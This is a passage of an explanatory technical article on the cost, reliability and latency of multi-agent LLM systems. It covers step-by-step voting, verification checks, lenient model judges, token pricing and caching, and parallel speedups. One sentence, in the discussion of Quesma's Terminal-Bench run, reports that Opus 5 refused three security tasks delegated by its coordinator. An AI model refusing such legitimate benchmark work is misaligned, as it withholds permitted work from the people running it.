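For a task of *s* steps, the chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. The table applies this formula to the full puzzle with *p* = 0.999, roughly the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues observed for short responses.

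| Required lead | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | effectively zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. The expected cost is approximately:

cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* / (*v* × (2*p* − 1))

Here *c* is the cost of one response and *v* is the share of responses that the system doesn't discard. Because *k* grows with ln *s*, total cost grows as *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the task. Giving each worker more moves raises the cost sharply, because two responses count as the same vote only if every move matches. With *p* = 0.999 and 10,000 moves per call, the formulas give a cost more than ten thousand times higher.

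MAKER discarded any response that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens and requested another. In early trials, a model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to repeat itself and often broke the format too. Accuracy dropped to about 90% once a response passed roughly 700 tokens. The strict format check also required each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, so it caught some wrong answers too. An earlier parser had repaired bad formatting instead of rejecting it. With that parser and a high length limit, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Strict rejection reduced the number of these steps.

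The full run, which required the winning answer to lead by three votes at each step, made no errors. Most steps were settled within three votes, but one took 18. In sample wrong answers for that step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer still won after more sampling. If the wrong answer had been more likely than the right one, extra votes would have made an error more likely.

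Small models were sufficient because each move was easy once the strategy was in the prompt. Some had per-step error rates comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models. Meyerson and colleagues estimated each candidate's accuracy on a sample of moves and then projected the cost of the whole task. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but they used GPT-4.1-mini for the full run because its projected cost was by far the lowest. Over a million calls, a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake.

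### How far the method carries over

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution, not problem-solving. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the achievement as the flawless execution of a known plan. The steps were known in advance and much alike, and each had one right answer that depended on a short description of the position. Those features also made it possible to measure *p* before paying for the full run.

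Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version on multiplication, in which the models created the subtasks themselves. The problems still had definite answers. Worker models proposed ways to split each problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every 5-digit by 5-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the 6-digit ones.

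*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, used a harder test called Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* coloured pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, and the prompt again contained the strategy. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle.

| Method | *n* = 11 (143 moves) | *n* = 12 (168 moves) | *n* = 13 (195 moves) |
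|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, lead of three votes | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The voting rule that worked for a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi failed within 195 moves of Checkers Jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, the model got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting on one of those few moves selects the wrong answer, and a worker that receives only the resulting position cannot detect the mistake. Whether voting will work therefore depends on *p* at the hardest step rather than on average accuracy.

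Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives workers back some of the context. If a batch of one-move predictions is unanimous, the system accepts the move. Otherwise, workers predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The system drops predictions that contradict moves already made, then takes a vote. At *n* = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. It also failed to detect mistakes when the whole batch agreed on them. At *n* = 17, GPT-5.2 needed batches of 70 predictions, and the token count rose to 43.5 million.

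On the hardest moves, o4-mini usually dropped one piece from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added one. Code that counted the pieces would have rejected those answers, much as MAKER's format check rejected positions with missing disks. Pushkin and Abbé did not test such a check, and they barred the models from using tools. They found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that voting among different models could help on this puzzle, despite the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found elsewhere.

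The contract task has few of the features that made the million-step run possible. The coordinator has to decide how to divide the work, sections vary in difficulty, and reasonable lawyers may disagree about whether a clause conflicts with policy. Voting could still work for narrow questions, such as the length of a notice period. It cannot correct for a plan that sends clauses 3 and 41 to different workers, because every voter on clause 41 would be missing the definition in clause 3.

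### Choosing a check

A check is most useful when it can detect errors the worker is likely to make and doesn't depend on the same judgement as the worker.

| Check | Suitable subtasks | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Program code, calculations, database changes | Faults in cases the test doesn't cover |
| Schema (required fields and allowed values) | Extraction and classification with a fixed format | Wrong answers in the right form |
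| Looking up quotations in the source | Findings based on a document | Misread quotations, relevant passages nobody quoted |
| Second model | Open questions of judgement | Mistakes both models make, incomplete work that looks finished |

In the contract example, each worker can quote the sentence that supports a finding, and a program can search for that sentence in the original. This catches invented text with little computation, but it doesn't show that the clause conflicts with policy. When a worker overlooks a conflict, there is no quote to search for, so finding omissions requires reading the section again.

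That second reader is usually a model, and models are lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that model judges caught about a fifth of the failures of agents handling customer transactions. The paper contrasts such judges with an earlier benchmark that compares the final state of the database with the intended one. That comparison doesn't rely on a judge noticing the fault, though it can't show where the work went wrong.

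Wrong approvals also outnumber wrong rejections in other settings. Among the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers models that operate computers, judges wrongly accepted work three times as often as they wrongly rejected it, and the ratio was still about two to one for the strongest judges. Across all judges, two thirds of errors were approvals of unfinished tasks.

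At these rates, checking helps much less in the contract example. If a judge catches 25% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct findings, close to the limits reported in *Beyond Consensus*, then with one retry all twelve findings are right about 83% of the time. That compares with 78% without any check and 97% with the check assumed earlier. Because only 2% of findings are wrong before checking, the judge would raise about eight false alarms for every real error it caught. These numbers are only an illustration, since judging contract findings may be easier or harder than judging feedback on code.

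Adding judges also raises the problem of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where a cheaper, specialised judge had wrongly assessed answers to medical questions. Three general models repeated 55.8% of its wrong verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. It is therefore sensible to use a checker from another company, though this only partly solves the problem.

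*Beyond Consensus* found that letting a minority of judges veto a result worked better than requiring a majority to reject it, although the judges' low detection rates still limited the gain. A small sample of human-labelled results was more useful for measuring quality, because it let the researchers correct for the judges' leniency and estimate the share of valid outputs to within 1.2%. This correction gives an operator a measured error rate to use instead of an assumed 2%, but it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong.

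## Where the money is saved and where it is spent again

Checks, retries and votes make a split system more reliable, but they add calls that the provider charges for. Planning the task, writing the briefs and combining the results also add calls. A split system is cheaper than a single strong model only if using smaller models saves more than these extra calls cost.

### What each call costs

The price of a call depends on three token counts:

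cost of a call = (uncached input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

The cost of a task is the sum over all its calls, including the failed ones. For GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, use the following prices, counting tokens in millions:

cost = $2 × uncached input + $0.10 × cached input + $10 × output

Output includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache. In the price list used in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), storing a token costs 25% more than reading it uncached, and reading it back costs 5% or 10% of the normal input price. At these prices, caching saves money as soon as one later call reads the same text.

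Splitting a task can save money in two ways. Workers can have a lower price per token, and each can have a shorter context, which reduces the number of input tokens billed. But the coordinator writes its plan and briefs at its own, usually higher, price, and each report is billed twice, once when the worker writes it and again when the coordinator reads it.

Every worker also needs its own instructions. Park and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the main model of a split system used 7.5 times as many tokens as a single-model agent, largely because it needed a long prompt explaining its special commands. Caching makes such a prompt cheap because every request repeats it. Caching also helps when many workers read the same document. *Recursive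 Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies this repeated reading as the main recurring cost of its design.

The provider's bill doesn't include engineering costs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes software for resuming a task after an error, tracing why an agent failed, and updating the system while agents are still working.

### The contract example, priced

Gu and Lin price the small model at a commercial provider's rates of $0.039 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost of the contract example in US cents, using these rates and the GPT-6.1-Sol prices, without caching.

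| Step | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model version | 12.00 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Split version: plan (frontier) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Split version: twelve workers (small) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Split version: memo (frontier) | 1.16 | 1.50 | 2.66 |
| Split version: total | 1.84 | 2.40 | 4.24 |

The split version costs about $0.042, or 28% of the $0.15 that the frontier model costs alone. All of this saving comes from cheaper tokens. If the twelve workers were frontier models too, the split version would cost about $0.23, about 50% more than the single-model version, because its models would read and write more tokens in total.

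The two frontier calls make up 79% of the cost of the split version, so an even cheaper worker would save little. For the same reason, some safeguards are very cheap. Copying the definitions section into all twelve briefs adds a tenth of a cent. Giving every section to three workers and taking a vote raises the total to 6 cents.

Suppose a frontier model does the checking instead, reading each section along with the worker's findings and writing a 100-token verdict. The twelve checks cost 16.6 cents and bring the total to nearly 21 cents, more than the frontier model would have cost alone. A failed memo is also expensive, because the company pays 19 cents in all if it then gives the whole contract to the frontier model.

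Caching can make the frontier model cheaper than the split version. Suppose the company wants a second memo checking the same contract against a different policy, and the provider still has the text in its cache. The frontier model now reads the contract for 0.6 cents instead of 12, and the second memo costs about 3.6 cents. A second run of the split version costs about 4.0 cents even with caching for the workers, because most of its cost comes from steps other than reading the contract.

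The amounts are also small in absolute terms. The split version saves about 11 cents per contract. A company that checks 1,000 contracts would save $108, which is unlikely to cover the cost of building and testing the system.

### Agents pay for the same text at every step

In the contract example, each model reads its material once. An agent instead calls the model, runs a tool such as a file search, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again with everything so far. This means the early material is part of the input at every later step.

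A hypothetical agent works for 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to its context. By the end, it has re-read a total of 4.95 million tokens, although its context never exceeded 100,000. At Gu and Lin's prices, this re-reading costs about $0.50 with caching and $9.90 without it, while reading the new material for the first time costs $0.20. If the work can be split into four separate subtasks of 25 steps each, the re-reading falls to 1.2 million tokens, because each subtask starts with an empty context.

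Park and colleagues found the same pattern in records of real agent sessions. Cached context accounted for up to 73% of the cost in the longest sessions, even though each cached token is so cheap. Among sessions of similar length in tokens, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as those with fewer.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Use Subagents* that dividing a task at the right point never increases this re-reading. They draw a dependency graph of the steps of a finished task, with an arrow wherever a later step would go significantly worse without an earlier one in its context. If an arrow is the only link between two parts of the task, they call it a bridge edge.

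If *c*(*x*) is the cost of keeping step *x* in the context for one further step, the total for a task of *T* steps in one context is:

*C* = *c*(*x*₁) × (*T* − 1) + *c*(*x*₂) × (*T* − 2) + … + *c*(*x*ₜ₋₁) × 1, where *t* = *T*

Now suppose a bridge edge divides the task into a left part and a right part. The lemma is:

*C*(left) + *C*(right) ≤ *C*(whole)

In a single context, the model re-reads all the steps on the left while it works on the steps on the right. After the division, the model working on the right re-reads only the one left-hand step it depends on, and only from the point where it needs that step. The single context would have re-read that step for at least as long, so the division removes some re-reading and adds none. The same argument applies to every further bridge edge.

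The proof assumes that the whole path of the task is known in advance and correctly divided, but a real coordinator has to guess where the bridge edges will be. The lemma covers only the cost of carrying context. It leaves out the cost of a plan, repeated instructions and written reports, as well as the possibility that a single agent could shorten its own context.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a wrong guess. The task was to build the video game Doom for a simulated computer. The system overlooked that the build settings depended on the computer's memory layout. One agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the result. Each round used more tokens without bringing the task closer to completion.

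The paper's own system, SAIGE, tries to create workers only at predicted bridge edges. On Deep Research Bench II, a test of long research reports, it scored 55.2 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 51.5 for a single agent. Input fell by only 2%, from 2,805 to 2,745 million tokens, while output rose from 7 to 20 million. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does for the OpenAI and Anthropic models priced earlier, the extra output costs slightly more than the reduction in input saves. With caching, it costs far more than the reduction saves. On tightly connected command-line tasks, SAIGE used more input and output than the single agent and scored slightly lower.

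Park and colleagues estimated the possible saving in another way. They had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on, then recalculated the cost as if each subtask had carried only the context it needed. The recalculated cost was 2% lower for the shortest sessions and 30% lower for those with more than 100,000 tokens of context. Like the lemma, this estimate benefits from hindsight, because it is based on finished sessions.

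A single agent can achieve part of this saving by removing old material from its context. Park and colleagues tested a small prediction program that deletes lines the agent is unlikely to need again, which cut the cost of coding tasks by 12%. Combining several techniques, including some that reduce the number of steps, cut the average cost by 23%, while accuracy fell to 97% of its previous level.

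But deleting text also costs money, because the provider can no longer reuse its cache for anything after the edit. If an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 deletes 20,000 tokens from a 50,000-token context, it saves less than half a cent per later step at the prices Park and colleagues paid. If the remaining 30,000 tokens must be cached again, that costs 16.5 cents, which the agent needs another 38 steps to recover.

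### Delegent: cheaper workers under a frontier model

Gu and Lin, at the University of Waterloo, tested both kinds of saving together with their system Delegent, which is built on Claude Code. A frontier model leads every task, decides what to delegate, and writes the final code or answer. A relay program sends the leading model's calls to the frontier provider and the workers' calls to a small model on a local graphics processor. Each worker starts with a fresh context and returns only a report, so its search results and test logs never enter the frontier model's context. Neither model receives extra training.

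A short instruction warns the frontier model that it pays for the full conversation again at every step, and can therefore save most by taking few steps itself. For coding tasks, the instruction tells it to:

- delegate finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug and running the tests, but make the code changes itself
- start independent subtasks together and ask for reports of at most 150 words
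- keep no separate task list
- check any fact in a report before a fix depends on it

For questions that require searching a collection of documents, the worker returns an answer with quoted evidence and a confidence level. The software then checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document and passes the result to the frontier model.

The main experiments used GPT-6.1-Sol as the frontier model and Qwen3.8-27B as the small one. The table gives the results on three sets of software tasks, with costs per task. The last column adds the small model's cost at the commercial rates used above.

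| Task set | Solved by frontier model alone | Solved with small model | Frontier cost alone | Frontier cost with small model | Total with small model paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 46 | 46 | $0.244 | $0.108 | $0.139 (57%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 tasks) | 63 | 63 | $0.617 | $0.227 | $0.266 (43%) |
| DeepSWE (50 tasks) | 29 | 29 | $2.110 | $0.704 | $0.806 (38%) |

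Both systems used prompt caching, so the saving doesn't come from giving only the split system that discount. The equal scores are encouraging, but 50 or 75 tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss of quality. The split system was also slower, with a median time of 38 minutes per DeepSWE task instead of 25.

On 694 search questions, the frontier model gave 663 correct answers both with and without the small model's help, but with help its cost fell to 41% of the original. This figure leaves out the cost of the small model, which made an average of 194 calls per question. Gu and Lin could not price those calls because their logs did not record the tokens. The frontier model's cost fell most, by 69% to 75%, where it otherwise had to read whole documents. It fell by only 37% on a collection where the model could use a command that returned just the matching lines.

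The small model did not need to be able to do the whole task alone. On 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 5 alone, and MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, solved none. As a worker on the full set of 50 tasks, MiniCPM5-2B did about as well as Qwen3.8-27B. The system solved 30 tasks, and the frontier cost fell to 34%.

### Long tasks save more

The saving grows with the amount of work the frontier model would otherwise do. Gu and Lin grouped the coding tasks by how many calls the frontier model made when it worked alone. On tasks that needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation cut the median frontier cost to about 60% of what it was without delegation, but 11% of these tasks cost more. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, the median fell to about a quarter, and none cost more.

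This pattern arises because a brief and a report cost about the same whether they replace 3 steps or 30, but 30 steps would have added more to the context that every later step has to re-read.

The savings also depend on how the frontier model works. On DeepSWE, GPT-6.1-Sol repeatedly edits, tests and fixes, taking 84 turns per task without Delegent. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more before it edits and takes 18. Adding a small model reduced Opus 5.5's cost only to 69% of the original, because it had much less routine work to hand over.

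### How much of the saving comes from the small model

Gu and Lin's "single-agent" baseline also used subagents. Claude Code can start them without Delegent, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so on 98% of DeepSWE tasks. Those subagents also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol and accounted for 53% of the cost. The experiment therefore replaces expensive workers with cheap ones and also changes the instruction. Gu and Lin tested the two changes separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks.

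| Leading model and workers | Delegent's instruction | Solved | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol with GPT-6.1-Sol | no | 29 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with Qwen3.8-27B | no | 28 | 55% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with MiniCPM5-2B | no | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with GPT-6.1-Sol | yes | 34 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 29 | 33% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with MiniCPM5-2B | yes | 30 | 34% |

The instruction alone cut the cost from 100% to 60%, and the small model then cut it to 33%. Gu and Lin therefore attribute about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the small model. But these shares depend on which change is applied first. The small model alone cuts the cost to 55%, and adding the instruction takes it to 33%, which would attribute two thirds of the saving to the small model. The savings overlap because the instruction removes some of the work that the small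 model would have made cheaper.

For a company deciding whether to add a small model, the frontier model with a good instruction (fourth row of the table) is a better baseline than the original one (first row). A good instruction costs almost nothing to write, and the frontier model with this instruction solved 34 tasks, more than any other arrangement. Including the price of Qwen3.8-27B, the mixed system cost about $1.39 per solved task, compared with $1.86 for the well-instructed frontier model and $3.64 for the original baseline. Adding the small model therefore saves about 25% against the better baseline and 62% against the original.

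The instruction also protects quality. Without it, the system with MiniCPM5-2B solved only 22 tasks. Such a weak worker seems to be usable because the frontier model makes the code changes.

### Systems that cost more

The software company Quesma had the opposite experience in 2026. It combined four Claude models in Claude Code and ran them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. Fable 5 planned and delegated, Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 reviewed it, and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The run solved 78% of the tasks and cost $1,178, about twice as much as the top entry on the leaderboard, a single model that scored 83.8%.

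Opus 5 accounted for 58% of the spending. Attempts with three to five handoffs cost $2.41 on average and succeeded 90% of the time, while those with six or more cost $9.51 and succeeded half the time. Quesma concludes that a coordinator's instructions should limit the number of handoffs. That may help, but difficult tasks probably cause both more handoffs and more failures, so a limit would not necessarily make the expensive attempts cheaper or more successful.

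Quesma's other suggestion, which it had not yet tried, is to give most of the implementation to a cheaper model. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) report discouraging evidence in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They tested teams on ProgramBench, where agents must recreate a program without seeing its source code. With GPT-5.6 Sol in charge, cheap GPT-5.6 Luna workers improved the result when they explored the original program before the coding began, but when the Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower and cost more than Sol alone.

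In that study, teams of only strong models scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Using Luna for the exploration kept 47.5% of the improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. This cheaper team still cost more than Sol working alone.

Anthropic's research system is also designed to get better results by using more tokens. In the version that scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone, an Opus 4 lead agent gave parallel searches to Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. The 15-fold token use that Santos cites is relative to an ordinary chat, but according to Anthropic, a single agent already uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. The factor of 15 therefore exaggerates the cost of splitting. The increase over a single agent is closer to a factor of four, and part of that may reflect harder tasks.

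Some of the extra tokens were wasted. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple queries. In another case, the lead agent's brief was so vague that two subagents duplicated each other's research on current supply chains while a third looked into a chip shortage from 2021. But Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, so for that kind of task, using more tokens is much of the reason the system works.

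A coordinator's cost is easy to overlook when the coordinator runs in separate software. In AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, a developer had Claude Opus 4.7 direct cheaper models that wrote a web application. The cheaper models cost $1.11 over two runs, according to the logs, and the developer estimated that Opus used another $11 to write briefs and inspect the results. Per run, the split system cost about one and a half times the $4 that Opus cost alone, and the coordinator accounted for about 90% of the bill. The developer concluded that the split system cost three times as much, but that figure compares the cost of two split runs with the cost of one run by Opus alone.

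### Why the results differ

| System | Model doing most of the work | Baseline | Cost relative to baseline | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Lin, DeepSWE | small | same frontier model with its own subagents | 38% | same number solved |
| Samway and colleagues, all-strong teams | strong | same model alone | 3 to 7 times | higher |
| Anthropic | mid-priced | single agents in general | about 4 times the tokens | 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone |
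| Quesma | strong | best single-model entry | about 2 times | lower |

Splitting a task saves money mainly when the workers replace the frontier model's work rather than add to it. In Delegent, a cheap model does searches and tests that the frontier model would otherwise do at a much higher price. The teams that Anthropic and Samway et al. built explore more possibilities than a single agent would, so they cost more even when every worker does something useful.

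In Quesma's system, an expensive model still did most of the work, and three other models added their own costs. Limited caching probably raised the cost further. Quesma reports that only 48% of the input came from the cache, whereas nearly all of the frontier model's input did in Gu and Lin's coding experiments. At Gu and Lin's prices, a million input tokens cost about $1.09 if 48% are cached and about $0.20 if 95% are.

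The baselines also differ. Gu and Lin started from a system whose subagents already ran at frontier prices, so there was a lot to save. Quesma compared its run with a different model on a public leaderboard, so its doubled cost reflects both the choice of models and the decision to split. Running Opus 5 alone on all 89 tasks would have separated these effects, but Quesma tested it alone only on the three security tasks that Opus 5 had refused when the coordinator delegated them.

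## How splitting a task adds or removes waiting time

A cheaper system can keep its user waiting longer. On the DeepSWE coding tasks, Delegent cut the cost by more than half, but its median time rose from 25 minutes to 38. ToolOrchestra's trained coordinator, by contrast, was cheaper than GPT-5 alone and more than twice as fast. The difference depends on how long each call takes and which calls have to wait for others.

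### The time one call takes

A request first travels over the network and may queue until the provider has a free machine. The model then reads the input and writes the output. Reading is fast because a model can process many input tokens at once. Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. The latency of a call, the time from the request to the usable result, is therefore:

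latency = delay + (input tokens / reading speed) + (output tokens / writing speed)

Reasoning counts as output, so even a one-word answer can take a long time.

To apply the formula to the contract example, suppose the frontier model has a delay of 0.5 seconds, reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 80. The small model has a delay of 0.3 seconds, reads 20,000 tokens per second and writes 150. These figures are invented. The table gives the time for each call in seconds.

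| Call | Delay | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model version (frontier) | 0.50 | 6.00 | 37.50 | 44.00 |
| Split version: plan (frontier) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.75 | 4.45 |
| Split version: one worker (small) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 3.27 |
| Split version: memo (frontier) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 18.75 | 19.83 |

Writing the notes and memo takes up 85% of the frontier model's 44 seconds, so halving their length would save almost 19 seconds. Halving the length of the contract would save 3 seconds.

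### From one call to a whole task

If the twelve workers run one after another, their times add up. The split version then takes 4.45 + 12 × 3.27 + 19.83 seconds, or about 63 seconds, which is 19 seconds longer than the frontier model alone. If the workers run in parallel, they take only as long as the slowest one, and the total falls to about 28 seconds.

Most of this improvement comes from running the workers in parallel rather than from using small models. Twelve frontier models working in parallel on the same sections would finish in about 30 seconds. The comparison also depends on the single model's notes, which make up half of what it writes. If it could write an equally good memo without them, it would finish in about 25 seconds, faster than the split version.

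*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defines a task's waiting time as the total time along its critical path, the chain of dependent calls that takes the longest. Making a call cheaper always lowers the bill, but making it faster shortens the wait only if it is on the critical path. Two systems can therefore cost the same and take very different amounts of time. Shi and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their table includes two ways of using a model without a team of agents, three earlier multi-agent systems, and their own system, LAMaS.

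| System | Correct | Cost per 1,000 questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call with step-by-step reasoning | 89.0% | $0.45 | 6.9 |
| Several answers and a vote | 89.9% | $1.86 | 10.6 |
| GDesigner | 93.3% | $1.79 | 32.3 |
| MaAS | 93.4% | $3.15 | 48.1 |
| AgentDropout | 93.1% | $5.38 | 81.2 |
| LAMaS | 93.7% | $0.77 | 11.7 |

Voting and GDesigner cost nearly the same, but GDesigner took three times as long. Voting can produce its answers in parallel, so its critical path contained 591 output tokens, compared with 1,624 for GDesigner.

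### When the steps run in sequence

Many agents can't run their subtasks in parallel, because they choose each subtask after seeing the result of the last one. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on tasks with apps, office documents and scientific data. A planner chooses the next subtask, an executor carries it out, and a summariser condenses the result for the next round. The same model fills all three roles. For comparison, each model also did the whole task in one growing context.

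They ran eleven models, four on a provider's servers through an API and seven on a local machine. The table shows the four API models and the two local ones whose times changed most in each direction.

| Model | Seconds, undivided | Seconds, with subtasks | Tokens, compared with undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (API) | 49 | 100 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B (API) | 67 | 88 | 2.2 times |
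| Qwen3-235B-A22B (API) | 78 | 120 | 1.9 times |
| Nemotron-Super-120B (API) | 509 | 613 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 257 | 390 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-14B (local) | 298 | 76 | 1.5 times |

Splitting the task multiplied every model's token count by 1.2 to 2.2. All four API models became slower. Of the seven local models, three became slower and four became faster, one of them by only three seconds.

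The token counts combine input and output, and a model takes far longer to write a token than to read one (125 times as long at the frontier speeds assumed above). A divided task can therefore process more tokens and still finish sooner if it involves more reading but less writing. Feng and colleagues don't say whether this happened with the local models. They compare times only within one model, because speed also depends on the provider and the hardware.

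The extra time brought some benefit. Without stored skills from earlier tasks, the agent with subtasks succeeded 24.8% of the time on average, compared with 22.1% for the undivided agent. The undivided agent solved more tasks when the time limit per task was short, but the agent with subtasks solved more when the limit was moderate.

### Why adding workers soon stops helping

In the parallel version of the contract task, the plan and the memo together take about 24 seconds. The workers can't start until the plan is ready, and the memo can't be started until the workers have finished. Adding more workers would not shorten the time spent on the plan or the memo.

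The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a share *f* of the work can run in parallel on *N* workers, Amdahl's law gives the speedup over doing everything in sequence:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

In the contract example, the workers account for 39 of the 63 seconds in the sequential version, so *f* is about 0.62. Twelve workers give a speedup of 2.3, and an unlimited number would give only 2.6, because the user would still wait 24 seconds.

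The best way to save time is therefore to shorten the memo. Cutting it from 1,500 tokens to 1,000 saves over 6 seconds, while doubling the small model's speed saves less than 2. Having a small model write the memo would save about 9 seconds, but using a weaker model here is risky because writing the memo requires reconciling contradictory findings.

Amdahl's law assumes that the sequential part stays the same size however many workers are added. In a split system it often grows with the number of workers, because the coordinator has to describe each subtask. A conventional program can define thousands of subtasks almost instantly, but Rose, Laws and colleagues (2026) point out in *APWA* that a language model can need seconds to describe one. At the frontier model's speed in the contract example, writing a separate 100-token brief for each of 2,500 workers would take 52 minutes.

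Their system, APWA, avoids this with subtask templates. The coordinator writes one description with placeholders, and software fills in a different piece of data for each worker. The coordinator in *Minions* used short programs to similar effect. A template works well when the subtasks are alike, but it makes it harder to include instructions that apply to only one piece.

Rose and colleagues tested APWA on summarising three long texts part by part, using various combinations of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. They also gave each text to GPT-5.4 mini in a single call.

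| Text | Size | Single call | APWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet* | 166 kB | 19 seconds | about 1.5 to 3 minutes |
| *The Dynasts* (a long verse drama by Thomas Hardy) | 942 kB | 76 seconds, but failed in 60% of attempts | about 2 to 4 minutes |
| *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* | 10,500 kB | always failed | about 4 to 6.5 minutes |

For the play, the single call was at least four times as fast and its summaries scored about as well. The Roman history is 63 times the length of the play, but APWA took only about two to three times as long to summarize it, because it ran more than 2,500 workers at once. At four characters per token, the history has about 2.6 million tokens, which is too long even for GPT-6 Astra, so it has to be split.

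A single call can also be faster because it does the work badly. On a task that involved finding private information in 512 records, the single call took 41 seconds and APWA took 67, but the single call scored 0.16 out of 1 for accuracy and APWA scored 0.77.

### Waiting for the slowest worker

The contract calculation assumed that all twelve workers take the same time. In practice, a busy server or an unusually long answer can hold one of them up. Engineers call the late worker a straggler. Suppose each worker is slow 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the twelve is slow is:

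1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

A problem that affects one call in twenty therefore delays almost half of all contracts. If a slow call takes 20 seconds instead of 3.3, the average wait rises from 28 seconds to 35.

One remedy is to send a duplicate of any late call and use whichever result arrives first. If the system sends the duplicate after 4 seconds, a contract waits for a slow call only when both copies are slow, which happens to about 3% of contracts. In most other cases, a straggler adds only about 4 seconds. This adds an average of 0.6 worker calls per contract, which costs very little with a small model. However, duplicates don't help much if the whole provider is overloaded, because they join the same queue.

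Majority voting can make slow calls more or less of a problem. If the system gives every section to three workers and waits for all 36 results, 84% of contracts include a slow call. If it accepts a result as soon as two workers agree, a section is late only when at least two of its three workers are slow. This delays about 8% of contracts, not counting cases where the first two answers differ.

Checks always add to the critical path, because a check can't start until the worker has finished, and a retry can't start until the check has finished. With the check assumed earlier, which catches 90% of errors, about a fifth of contracts need at least one retry. If the check also rejects 10% of correct findings, the share rises to 77%. Frequent false alarms therefore increase waiting time more than they increase cost.

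### When parallel workers are slower than one agent

LLMCompiler (2023) was an early attempt to shorten the wait by running tool calls in parallel. It plans the calls, works out which depend on others, and starts the independent ones together. According to *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), several later systems also plan parallel work from a graph of the task. One of them, DynTaskMAS, uses graphs that can change as the work proceeds.

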